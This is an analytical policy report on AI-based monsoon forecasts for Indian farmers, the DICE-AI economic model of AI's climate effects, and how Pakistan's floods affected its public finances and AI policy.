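Between 31% and 52% of surveyed farmers adjusted sowing and land preparation because of the forecasts, according to the Indian government's press office, PIB. Government call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar carried out the surveys (Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026)). The planned samples were large, at 7,275 and 4,050 farmers, but farmers adjust their plans every year, and some may have told a government caller what they thought the government wanted to hear. Without a comparison group, the figures probably overstate the effect.

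In *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025*, Precision Development, a non-profit that designed the messages, sets out the plan for a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks got voice calls and texts, and farmers in 61 got only texts. The results can show whether a call adds anything to a text, but not whether a forecast is better than none.

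An earlier trial in about 250 villages is more informative. Marcou (2026), in *The rains are coming*, reports that farmers cut back their investment if they had expected a longer season than the one forecast, and invested more if they had expected a shorter one. Both changes make sense for farmers who believed the forecast.

Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should look at such decisions rather than at harvests. A cautious farmer might respond to a drought risk by buying hardy seed with a lower yield. If the rains are good, the harvest will be smaller than it could have been, but the choice was still reasonable. The argument works only if farmers understand the forecast, and a finance ministry can't use it to work out how much the benefit is worth. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-directs the Chicago initiative, says the forecasts likely generate more than $100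 for farmers per dollar of public money. That is plausible because text messages are so cheap, but it is an estimate, and nobody has measured the return for the 2025 programme.

### The national system of 2026

On 12 May 2026 the IMD launched its own version. Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026) describes weekly forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. The system combines conventional models with AI and has an error of around four days, according to the minister for earth sciences (quoted in Rediff, 2026). The blocks are far smaller than the squares used in 2025, which makes the forecasts easier to use but not necessarily more accurate.

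On 15 May the IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) cite this nine-day error as a warning of how large errors could be for a single field. The season's rainfall was about 12% below normal, mainly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific (Dayanidhi, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 report card*).

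The Kerala forecast gave one date for one coastline, so it is weak evidence about the block forecasts. A proper check would compare each Wednesday's forecasts with rain gauge readings, as Aitken and colleagues did for 2025. Saha and colleagues also want advice that turns climate information into decisions for a particular field, and a better onset date supplies only part of that.

### How a learned weather model works

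A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It starts from the best available estimate of current conditions and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, usually in steps of a few minutes. Clouds are often smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas.

A learned model skips most of this. Developers train it on a record such as ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, in four steps:

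1. Give a neural network the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment.
2. Have it predict the state about six hours later.
3. Measure the average difference between the prediction and the record.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the difference, and repeat with many other moments.

To make a forecast, the operator gives the trained network today's weather, then feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Nothing in the procedure enforces the laws of physics, so the forecasts are consistent with them only to the extent that the network has learned to reproduce real weather.

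Training takes a lot of computing, but running the model takes little. ECMWF says AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its conventional system. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting conditions can lead to a completely different outcome. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often each outcome occurs. Marcou notes that physics-based services can manage only tens of runs, even on supercomputers, while a learned model makes thousands possible.

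NeuralGCM is a hybrid. It solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as clouds.

| Type of model | How it moves the weather forward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Solves equations, with approximations for small processes | ECMWF's conventional model |
| Learned | Predicts the next state from patterns in past weather | AIFS |
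| Hybrid | Solves equations for large-scale flow and learns the rest | NeuralGCM |
| Climate emulator | Learns like a weather model, with corrections for long runs | ACE2 |

### Why climate is harder

A 50-year climate simulation that advances six hours at a time takes about 73,000 steps. An error too small to notice in a 15-day forecast can build up until the simulated atmosphere becomes unrealistic or the run breaks down.

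If a model wrongly added one watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and none of it escaped, the air would warm by about 3°C in a year. The real energy imbalance behind global warming is roughly that size, so a climate model has to account for energy very precisely. A weather forecast covers too short a period for such an error to matter.

The future will also contain conditions missing from the training data. A network trained on weather since 1979 has no examples of an atmosphere with twice as much carbon dioxide. Most current models also leave out much of the ocean and land. In the monsoon tests, NeuralGCM used average sea temperatures for the time of year because the data it needed were not available in real time. Information about El Niño could enter the model only through the winds and moisture in its starting conditions.

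Hybrids and emulators have solved some of these problems. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth says NeuralGCM reproduced temperatures over a past 40-year period more accurately than traditional atmospheric models. But its developers' paper, *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

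ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an emulator learned entirely from data. Watt-Meyer and colleagues report in *ACE2* (2025) that it can simulate about 1,500 years in a day of computing and remain stable indefinitely. It corrects its output at each step so that it conserves dry air and moisture. Given observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, it reproduced the global temperature trend of the past 80 years. Its responses were less realistic when the researchers changed carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately, probably because the two rose together in the training data, which makes it hard to learn the effect of each. Projecting the climate under a new emissions policy requires knowing these separate effects.

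ACE2 is more convincing over a season. *Skilful global seasonal predictions from a machine learning weather model trained on reanalysis data* (Kent, Scaife and colleagues, 2025) reports its predictions for 23 past winters. Its forecasts of the main pressure pattern over the North Atlantic correlated at 0.47 with what happened, and its pattern of successes resembled that of a leading physics-based model. It had more trouble with the extreme winter of 2009–10.

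### Storms and records outside the training data

Climate change makes it more important to forecast weather that nobody has recorded before. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and Hassanzadeh, who both also worked on the Indian benchmark, and their colleagues tested whether AI models can do this. The team trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on data that left out every moment with a tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest categories. They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

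The version trained only on weaker storms could not forecast the strongest ones accurately. Standard accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because all the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. Other versions, trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A country may therefore get a usable warning of a storm that is new to its coast, but it should not count on one for a storm stronger than any in the training data.

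In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based forecast with versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real record-breaking events. The physics-based forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too mild, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record.

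It is unclear whether newer models do better, because these experiments used models from 2022 and 2023 and neither included NeuralGCM or AIFS. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to other models that learn in a similar way, as most still do. A hybrid might extrapolate better because part of it solves physical equations, but that needs testing. The monsoon pause of 2025 is only mildly encouraging, because dry spells had occurred in June before, even though the timing of this one was odd. In May 2026 Marcou described individual storms and floods as the Chicago team's next scientific project, and left open whether AI would match traditional models on them.

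For now, a weather service has good reason to use AI for routine forecasts and keep a physics-based model for warnings of extreme events. But poor countries were attracted to AI partly because they could not afford physics-based models, so they may still have to rely on international centres for warnings of the most dangerous weather.

### Public forecasts and private models

India's 2025 forecasts depended on NeuralGCM, a model that Google built. Google published the model's trained parameters, so the ministry's partners could run it on their own machines without asking permission. Graham and Hoyer (2025), who work at Google Research, present the programme as a success for the model in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*.

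Open release protected India because a company cannot recall copies that others already hold, and because anyone can test an open model against local records. By contrast, FuXi-S2S's developers did not release its parameters, so Masiwal and colleagues could use only the past forecasts that the developers had chosen to publish, with just three years outside the training period. Nobody can recall a public model, which is mostly an advantage for weather models but a problem for regulators when frontier models have dangerous abilities.

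Having the parameters does not make a weather service independent. If Google kept its next model private, a service that had let its other skills lapse would be stuck with an ageing one. Aitken and colleagues thank Google staff for help with running NeuralGCM, which suggests that even expert users needed some support. Every forecast also needs fresh data on the state of the atmosphere. In 2025 NeuralGCM started from US government data and AIFS from ECMWF's. If either source stopped, the model that used it would be of little use until someone adapted it to another source. Private models still depend on public bodies to do the expensive work of observing the weather.

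Compute is less of a concern for AI weather forecasting than for most of AI. An ordinary computer can often run a weather model once it is trained, so a moratorium on large data centres would not stop India's forecasts. Rules for frontier models also have little bearing on NeuralGCM, which is a specialised tool. Governments can therefore restrict frontier AI without giving up better monsoon forecasts, and the success of those forecasts is a poor argument against such restrictions.

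India has reduced its dependence by using several sources. The 2025 blend included a public European model and the IMD's own rainfall records, and the 2026 system adds models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. The Chicago group is also training Indian scientists to run and evaluate the models. Countries with smaller weather services will find this harder. *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* lists Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries where the approach is spreading.

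### AI in climate decisions

A forecast informs a decision, but AI is sometimes also used to recommend what to decide. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, raise three main concerns about how this could affect democratic control.

An AI system that searches for the best policy needs a numerical goal, and someone has to decide how much each aim counts. That political choice can be hidden in the software before politicians or voters debate the options. In farming, for instance, a system that maximises yields and carbon savings may displace traditional ways of managing land that serve aims nobody has quantified. Machen and Pearce also expect influence to shift from ecologists and local people to software engineers and the companies that employ them. Their third concern is accountability, because when a decision draws on many datasets, models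 and contractors, the people involved can blame one another for a mistake.

The case for wider use is that existing decisions are often slow and based on poor information. Machen and Pearce accept that satellite images and AI can reveal illegal deforestation that inspectors would miss, but they add that exposure helps only where a government is willing and able to act. Opaque modelling also predates AI. By their own account, economic models of climate change already influence which places governments protect from flooding, and critics have found serious biases in them. A well-documented AI tool could improve on a bad spreadsheet. Their argument is strongest as a demand for public scrutiny of any model that shapes policy, whether or not it uses AI.

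They propose that governments treat AI as one source of knowledge among many, build it for specific purposes, open its assumptions to debate by experts and the public, and give weight to knowledge that is hard to quantify.

The monsoon programme does fairly well by these standards. It sent probabilities instead of instructions, because a farmer with irrigation or a second income can take risks that would ruin a neighbour without either. The researchers also changed the definition of onset because farmers in focus groups did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon. The choice of areas to leave out was more like the hidden decisions that Machen and Pearce fear. The researchers explained it in their papers, but few of the affected farmers will have read them.

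Responsibility for a wrong forecast would be hard to divide among Google, ECMWF, the Chicago team and the ministry. Marcou answers that the ministry made the final decision to send the messages, and farmers can vote against the government. But voting does not compensate a farmer for a lost crop, and voters can hardly judge a probability forecast from one bad season.

### Whether forecasts strengthen governments

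Better forecasts could free up government capacity if they reduced disaster losses and the emergency spending that follows. The Indian evidence is mostly about farmers, so it doesn't yet show this effect.

The drought of 2026 gives a hint of how much forecasts help the government prepare. In April the IMD predicted that the season's rainfall would be 92% of average, and it later lowered this to 90%, close to the eventual 88%. The government then rushed to update decade-old contingency plans for 150 to 200 vulnerable districts (Shagun's *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact*, 2026). In August the earth sciences minister told parliament that the forecast had given advance guidance for planning (IANS's *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon*, 2026). The minister is responsible for the IMD, so this is not an independent assessment. The warning also came from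 the seasonal forecast of total rainfall, not from the AI onset forecasts. The age of the plans suggests that forecasting was not the only thing holding the government back.

A convincing test would study officials as well as farmers. States could give the new forecasts, with help in using them, to a random selection of district governments a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare when each district released seed or arranged extra water, how much it spent on relief per hectare of failed crops, and how many staff it had to move from other work. If the districts with forecasts acted earlier but spent as much on relief and moved as many staff, the forecasts would have helped farmers without strengthening the state.

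Linking better forecasts to AI governance would require more evidence, because money saved on drought relief could go to roads, tax cuts or further relief. Researchers would have to find that, after a bad season, governments with better warnings kept more money and skilled staff available for regulating technology than similar governments without them. The comparison should also include years when the forecast was wrong, since a government that acts on a false alarm can lose money and public trust.

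## An economic model of AI and climate policy together

Most estimates of AI's effect on the climate compare the emissions from data centres with the emissions AI might prevent elsewhere. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) also count the economic growth AI may bring, since a larger economy tends to use more energy. They add AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. They find that AI increases warming, and that cutting emissions makes it worth investing more in AI. The second result challenges the view that spending on climate and spending on AI compete for the same money.

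### How DICE works

The economist William Nordhaus first developed DICE around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, which treats the world as a single economy and moves forward in five-year steps:

1. Workers and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) produce the world's output.
2. Production emits greenhouse gases, apart from the share that people pay to prevent.
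3. The gases build up in the air and warm the planet.
4. Warming destroys part of the output: 3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C.
5. People consume some of what remains and invest the rest, which adds to the capital for the next step.

A computer then searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives people the most welfare over time. Extra consumption counts for less if it comes later or goes to richer people. The solution is what a single planner for the whole world would choose. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* notes that this planner has perfect foresight about the price of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

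Modellers can also fix climate policy in advance. In the weak-policy case, the average carbon price is $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, which would bring it to about $43 in 2100.

### What DICE-AI adds

Ye and colleagues give AI its own sector, with its own capital and workers:

AI output: y = A_AI × K_AI^α × L_AI^(1−α)

Here K_AI is AI capital, L_AI is the number of AI workers, A_AI is the sector's level of technology and α is capital's share of the sector's income. AI output then affects production in the rest of the economy:

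world output: Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

A is productivity, and γ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. AI automates tasks, which raises γ from 30% towards a ceiling. It also speeds up productivity growth:

growth of A = growth in DICE + θ × (y − y_base) × A^(−β)

The term y_base is the AI output already implicit in DICE's forecasts, so only AI output beyond it adds to growth, and θ sets how strongly. The last term slows further gains as productivity rises, because new ideas become harder to find.

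Emissions depend on both kinds of capital:

emissions before abatement = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

σ and σ_AI are the emissions per dollar of ordinary capital and AI capital. AI capital starts out roughly twice as carbon-intensive. Ω is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, for example to run buildings and factories more efficiently. It grows with AI output but can never exceed 10%.

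AI also helps people adapt, through better weather warnings for instance, so the damage from a given amount of warming (T, in °C) falls as AI capital grows:

damage, as a share of output = [0.58 + 0.42 × (K_AI in 2020 ÷ K_AI)^0.1736] × 0.003467 × T²

In 2020 the bracket equals 1. By 2050 AI capital is 54 times as large and the bracket is 0.79, so 3°C of warming would reduce output by about 2.5% instead of 3.1%. Ye and colleagues assume that unlimited AI capital would halve the damage in sectors such as farming and health, but they acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the size of this benefit. The benefit is also only loosely tied to the amount of AI capital, since AI weather forecasts, for example, need little compute.

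The last equation divides up the world's income:

Y × (1 − damage − cost of emission cuts) = consumption + ordinary investment + AI investment

In any single year, therefore, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be spent on AI. Any benefit to AI from climate policy in this model must come over time.

The paper considers two cases for AI. "ICT-like" AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communications technology did, and output per person grows by 2.1% a year late in the century, compared with 1.8% in DICE. AI that resembles an industrial revolution ("IR-like") raises growth to 4.1% by 2100. The ICT-like case is very cautious, because AI adds only 0.265% to productivity over the decade to 2030. The IR-like case is not an upper limit, since Spencer and Singh cite a scenario with growth of 18% a year if developers achieve artificial general intelligence.

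### Emissions under weak climate policy

| Annual emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | ICT-like AI | IR-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| DICE without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by a larger economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by the AI sector itself | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by uses of AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

Without AI, DICE gives 3.4°C of warming, so AI adds 0.1°C or 0.8°C. The paper does not give the emissions savings for 2100, but they can be calculated from its other figures. In both columns, AI saves about 10% of what emissions would otherwise be that year. This is nearly the most the equations allow, while AI's own capital keeps growing.

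Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by about 28% in the ICT-like case, and 90% in the IR-like case, to cancel the emissions it adds. The totals for 2100 imply 27% and 50%. The 90% figure may reflect a stricter test, such as matching emissions in earlier years too. All of these figures exceed the highest estimate of savings in the paper's survey, which is 24% and applies to only three sectors.

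### How much of AI's benefit is lost

The paper expresses changes in welfare as equivalent permanent changes in consumption. ICT-like AI is worth a 7.6% rise, but under weak policy the extra warming reduces that gain by 1.6 percentage points, or about a fifth. IR-like AI is worth an 87% rise, and the extra warming reduces that gain by 23 points, or about a quarter.

| Climate policy | Share of ICT-like gains lost | Share of IR-like gains lost |
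|---|---|---|
| Weak, without AI-assisted adaptation | 36% | 30% |
| Weak | 21% | 27% |
| 2°C limit | 11% | 3% |
| Best carbon tax | 4% | 1% |

In every row, AI leaves people much better off on balance. The "best" carbon tax balances the cost of emission cuts against the damage they prevent. It allows warming of 2.8°C by 2100 with ICT-like AI and 3.3°C with IR-like AI, so the 2°C limit costs more.

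Fast growth lowers the optimal carbon tax at first. With IR-like AI, the tax starts at $36 a tonne in 2025, compared with $69 in DICE, probably because the people who suffer the damage later will be far richer and better able to adapt. By 2100 it is $557, compared with $356 in DICE. Readers who think warming above 2°C is unacceptable will not find these taxes optimal.

### Why cutting emissions raises AI investment

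With ICT-like AI, the best rate of AI investment in 2100 is 3.3% of world output under weak climate policy and 3.7% under a 2°C limit. With IR-like AI, the rate rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. Ye and colleagues explain that warming reduces future output and therefore the return on AI capital, so preventing the damage makes AI a better investment. If warming did no damage, the rate with ICT-like AI would be about 3.7%, so the 2°C limit restores nearly all of the lost investment.

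The paper's tables do not list investment rates, but they allow a partial check of them. They give the spending on emission cuts under the 2°C limit and its ratio to AI investment, which imply AI investment in 2100 of about $33 trillion in the ICT-like case and $420 trillion in the IR-like case. If these sums are 3.7% and 12.7% of output, the world economy grows by an average of 2.4% or 4.1% a year from 2020 to 2100, which broadly fits the paper's assumptions. The tables do not allow this check for the 5.1% figure, which is the one that makes the result striking. One sentence in the text also appears to give an ICT-like rate of 3.64% for 2050, which cannot be right because the rate for that year is only about 2.1% even without climate damage. The 3.64% is probably the 2100 rate under the best carbon tax.

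Lost output alone seems too small to explain the IR-like result. The damage formula gives a loss of about 6% of output at 4.2°C, before adaptation. Damage keeps growing after 2100, but it would still be surprising if lost output alone cut the best investment rate by more than half.

A second reason is probably that, when climate policy is fixed and weak, the planner can reduce emissions mainly by investing less, and AI capital is a very large source of emissions. In this case the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, reaches $4,239 in 2100. (The paper's text gives $4,107, which its table lists as the value without AI-assisted adaptation.) At that value, the AI sector's emissions in 2100 alone would do more than $150 trillion of damage. The planner therefore holds back on AI, but can invest freely once a strict climate policy deals with the emissions.

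Real AI companies do not pay for the damage their emissions cause, so weak climate policy gives them little reason to build fewer data centres. A carbon tax would raise their electricity bills immediately, while the benefits of a cooler planet would be shared by everyone and arrive over decades. The result therefore shows what would be best for the world as a whole, and does not predict that a carbon tax would lead companies to build more data centres.

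The model is still a good argument against the competition view. Even though AI and emission cuts draw on the same income each year, the best plan spends heavily on both. Under the best carbon tax in 2100, the planner spends 29 cents on cutting emissions for every dollar of AI investment with ICT-like AI, and 22 cents with IR-like AI. The second ratio is lower because IR-like AI is more profitable, but total spending on emission cuts is almost ten times as high as with ICT-like AI. Ye and colleagues conclude that the balance depends mainly on how profitable AI is and much less on how much it emits.

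### How bad the damage might be

Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage formula is not well suited to warming above 4°C, where evidence is very limited. The IR-like case under weak policy passes 4°C before 2100 and eventually reaches 6.9°C. The formula also has no thresholds beyond which losses suddenly increase, and the studies behind it generally omit extreme events and social unrest. DICE includes a rough allowance for missing harms, but the missing harms are the ones most likely to weaken a government.

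Ye and colleagues try two other damage formulas. The milder one has a loss of about 2.1% of output at 3°C. In the harsher one, warming slows economic growth itself, by about 0.6 percentage points a year at 3°C, so the losses compound. Under weak policy, climate costs offset 5% of the gains from ICT-like AI with the milder formula and 106% with the harsher one, which means the extra warming outweighs AI's benefits. The best carbon tax would reduce that 106% to 8%.

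The one-fifth figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed climate damage, but the case for climate policy gets stronger as the damage gets worse. Under the mild damage formula, the 2°C limit would cost more than it saved, and 16% of the ICT-like gains would be lost, compared with 5% under weak policy. A moderate carbon tax does better in that case.

The weight given to future generations also matters. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* puts the cost of a tonne of CO2 at $185, nearly three times DICE's $66 for 2020 under current policies. Most of the gap comes from discounting, which gives future losses less weight. At a similar discount rate of 2%, DICE gives $176. When Ye and colleagues use the low discount rate from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, the share of gains lost under weak policy rises to 32% for ICT-like AI and 45% for IR-like AI.

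### Whether the model overstates AI's emissions

The AI sector's 40 billion tonnes in the IR-like case would exceed the whole world's 2024 emissions from burning fuel, which the IEA's *AI and climate change* puts at 35 billion tonnes. Several assumptions push the AI sector's figure up.

Ye and colleagues set the AI sector's emissions in 2020 at 220 million tonnes, based on estimates for all data centres, even though data centres also did other work. They divide this by $0.95 trillion of capital, a figure based on AI investment alone, which overstates the emissions per dollar of AI capital. In their model, the carbon intensity of AI capital falls much faster than that of other capital at first, but at the same rate from 2050. AI therefore never runs entirely on clean power unless climate policy forces it to.

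If the carbon intensity of ordinary capital fell by 1.5% a year, the rate at which the carbon intensity of output initially falls in DICE, the carbon intensity of AI capital would be about a third of its 2020 level by 2050. The $51.5 trillion of AI capital that the paper projects by then would emit roughly 4 billion tonnes a year, more than ten times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035. Emissions would have to grow by about 18% a year between 2035 and 2050 to reach that level.

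The effect of growth on emissions may also be too strong in the ICT-like case. The IEA's summary estimates that an AI-driven boost to the economy could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The detailed chapter by Spencer and Singh gives 0.9% to 2.6% for energy and 1.3% to 3.8% for GDP, so the summary may have rounded the GDP range by mistake. On the chapter's figures, energy demand rises by about 0.7% for each 1% of extra output, because AI mostly boosts knowledge-based services and rich countries, where energy use responds weakly to income.

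In DICE-AI, by contrast, ICT-like AI raises output per person by about 14% by 2100, but the larger economy raises emissions by 21%. Emissions rise with the amount of capital, and automation requires more machines. The model has no separate service industries that growth could shift into.

Rough calculations show how much these two assumptions matter. The calculations ignore feedback between the parts of the model and apply the IEA's ratio for energy in 2035 to emissions in 2100.

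| ICT-like AI under weak policy | Change in 2100 emissions due to AI (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| As published | +14.4 |
| Growth raises emissions by 0.7% for each 1% of output | +8.3 |
| The AI sector emits nothing | +5.5 |
| Both changes | −0.6 |

Correcting either assumption alone would leave AI as a net polluter, but correcting both would bring its effect close to zero. The finding that ICT-like AI worsens climate change is therefore plausible but not secure, and 0.1°C is in any case small compared with the uncertainty about climate policy. The IEA likewise finds that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth could.

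### Studies that expect AI to cut emissions

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Green and intelligent*. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions in three sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year, while data centres would add only 0.4 to 1.6 billion. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible low-carbon products would be with and without AI, then converted the ratings into market shares based on how earlier technologies spread.

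About 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving comes from getting more electricity out of wind and solar farms, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion from shared and electric cars. The rest depends on AI helping to develop better substitutes for meat and dairy. At the top of the range, these substitutes provide more than half of the total saving and take 27% to 50% of the market, which is a lot to expect by 2035 because people have to like them.

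The two papers' estimates of these savings are closer than their titles suggest. Ye and colleagues assume that AI saves 3 billion tonnes in 2035, close to the bottom of the range in *Green and intelligent*. But *Green and intelligent* leaves out AI's effects on economic growth and polluting industries, and the extra consumption when AI makes things cheaper. Its estimates also stop in 2035, before most of the growth in DICE-AI happens, so AI could reduce emissions for a decade and still increase them later.

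The IEA is more cautious about the emissions savings. It estimates that they could reach 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times its main projection for data centre emissions, but sees "no momentum" towards the widespread adoption they would require. It adds that other changes could cancel the savings, for example if driverless cars drew people away from public transport. Spencer and Singh put the possible energy savings in 2035 at about 14 exajoules and the extra demand from AI-driven growth at 6 to 19 exajoules. They do not combine these with data centre demand into one net figure, because the estimates differ so much in scope and reliability.

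He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, do attempt a net figure for the United States, leaving out data centres. For each sector, at full adoption, they calculate:

change in energy use = energy affected by AI × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1] + energy for new services

Using 20% less energy per unit of activity, for example, saves energy overall only if activity grows by less than 25%. The researchers find that AI would save a little energy in commercial buildings, since cheaper heating does not make a firm want many more offices. It would raise energy use in industry and transport, where lower costs lead to more production and more journeys. The net increase would be about 630 TWh a year across all fuels, more than three times the electricity US data centres used in 2023.

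This supports the idea that AI's effects on the wider economy can outweigh those of data centres, but the size of the increase is doubtful. No estimates of this rebound exist for AI in these sectors, so He and colleagues use estimates for other technologies. At the midpoints of their ranges, activity in the affected part of transport grows by about 70%, but the long-run estimate they cite for road transport is 32%. At 32%, energy use there would rise by about 6% instead of 38%, before counting any new services.

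### One planner for the whole world

DICE's planner applies one carbon price in every country and enforces it perfectly, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. A real government that cuts emissions pays the cost itself and shares the benefit with every other country. For a country that hosts many AI companies, taxing their emissions could be a net loss even if a global tax would be a gain. Climate policy and AI investment can therefore conflict within one country even though they support each other worldwide.

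The model also has a single representative household, so it adds up gains and losses without showing how they are distributed. AI's benefits may go largely to the owners of capital, whose share of income can rise from 30% to as much as 40% in the IR-like case. A farmer in a hot country could lose a harvest to warming and own no AI shares. Ye and colleagues say that they leave out income distribution. Compensating the losers would take taxes and transfers between countries, which the model does not include.

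DICE-AI also leaves out the risk of accidents, misuse and loss of control, and more investment in AI always brings more output. This matters most for the recommendation to invest 12.7% of world output in AI, because a faster build-up could leave less time for testing and regulation. ICT-like AI is worth a 7.6% rise in consumption, so a one-in-ten chance of losing everything would outweigh that gain. IR-like AI offers much more, but a planner who took the risk of catastrophe seriously might still choose to invest more slowly, even if the world controlled its emissions well.

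## Disasters and the capacity to regulate: Pakistan and California

Some researchers fear that climate disasters and unrest, which DICE mostly leaves out, will weaken governments so much that they regulate AI badly or not at all. The argument has five steps:

1. A flood, fire or storm does heavy damage.
2. Relief and rebuilding strain the budget while the damaged economy pays less tax.
3. The government loses skilled staff or moves them to other work, and politicians have less time for anything else.
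4. Hardship leads to unrest or armed conflict.
5. The government passes weak AI rules, passes them late or fails to enforce them.

Unrest isn't essential, since a lack of money or time could weaken regulation in a peaceful country too.

### Pakistan's floods and public finances

Floods in 2022 affected 33 million people in Pakistan and killed more than 1,730. World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists, concluded that climate change had probably made the rain heavier, by up to 50% in some of its models. The government and international agencies jointly estimated damage to homes, crops, roads and other assets at $14.9 billion, further economic losses at $15.2 billion, and the cost of rebuilding at $16.3 billion at least (World Bank, *Pakistan flood damages and economic losses over USD 30 billion*, 2022).

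That was 4.3% of Pakistan's GDP and more than a third of a year's government revenue, based on the figures in the IMF's *Pakistan Third Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2026). The fiscal year ends on 30 June, so the 2022 floods fall mostly in 2022/23.

| | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 6.2% | −0.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
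| Public debt (share of GDP) | 77.3% | 78.5% | 70.2% | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| Interest payments (share of GDP) | 4.8% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Development spending (share of GDP) | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Tax revenue (share of GDP) | 10.4% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| Foreign currency reserves | $9.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.5 billion | $17.8 billion |

The interest figures are the gap between the overall budget balance and the balance before interest.

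The floods explain only part of how badly Pakistan's economy did that year. Growth fell by 6.4 percentage points, while the assessment put the direct loss of output at about 2.2% of GDP, roughly a third of the fall. Inflation reached 29%, and by the end of the fiscal year the country's reserves covered less than a month of imports.

The budget does show strain. Geo News' *Govt to cut PSDP by Rs150b for relief* reported a plan to move up to 150 billion rupees from the 800 billion rupee federal development budget into flood relief. Dawn reported that federal development spending from July to October 2022 was almost 45% lower than a year earlier, and mentioned both the floods and rising interest payments. Interest payments probably did more lasting harm. They rose by two percentage points of GDP in a single year, and the government reduced its deficit before interest from 3.1% of GDP to 1.0%.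 If its debt had been cheaper, the government could have borrowed to rebuild.

Debt then fell as a share of GDP, partly because inflation raised GDP in rupees. Tax revenue is a better guide to state capacity, because the ability to raise money is a basic part of it. Revenue dipped slightly in the flood year and by 2025/26 was well above its level before the floods. A lending programme required Pakistan to raise more tax, so the increase can't be credited to the floods. But the damage to the state's finances was evidently not permanent.

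Pakistan flooded again between July and September 2025. Dunya News' *2025 floods inflicted Rs822 billion loss, killed over 1,000 people* (2026) reports that the government cut its growth target from 4.2% to between 3.5% and 3.9%. The floods caused 822 billion rupees (about $2.9 billion) in damage, a fifth of the damage in 2022. This figure does not include total economic losses, as the planning minister explained in APP's *Recent floods claimed over 1,000 lives, caused $2.9 bln damages in Pakistan*. Arab News' *IMF rules out increasing Pakistan’s $1.4 billion climate resilience loan despite floods* shows that Pakistan could not count on extra help from the IMF.

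Even so, the IMF (2025) praised the government for keeping to its budget target while paying for urgent relief. Farming grew by 2.9% over the fiscal year despite the floods. By December 2025 the budget surplus before interest was larger than the target, but the IMF attributes this mainly to "expenditure compression". A government can meet a budget target by doing less, so meeting it doesn't prove that its ministries were working well.

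### Pakistan's AI policy

The floods do not appear to have delayed Pakistan's AI policy. Any delay should have been most visible soon after October 2022, but the IT ministry introduced a draft national AI policy in May 2023 (Iqbal 2023, *Pakistan's Draft National AI Policy*), when the country was close to running out of foreign currency.

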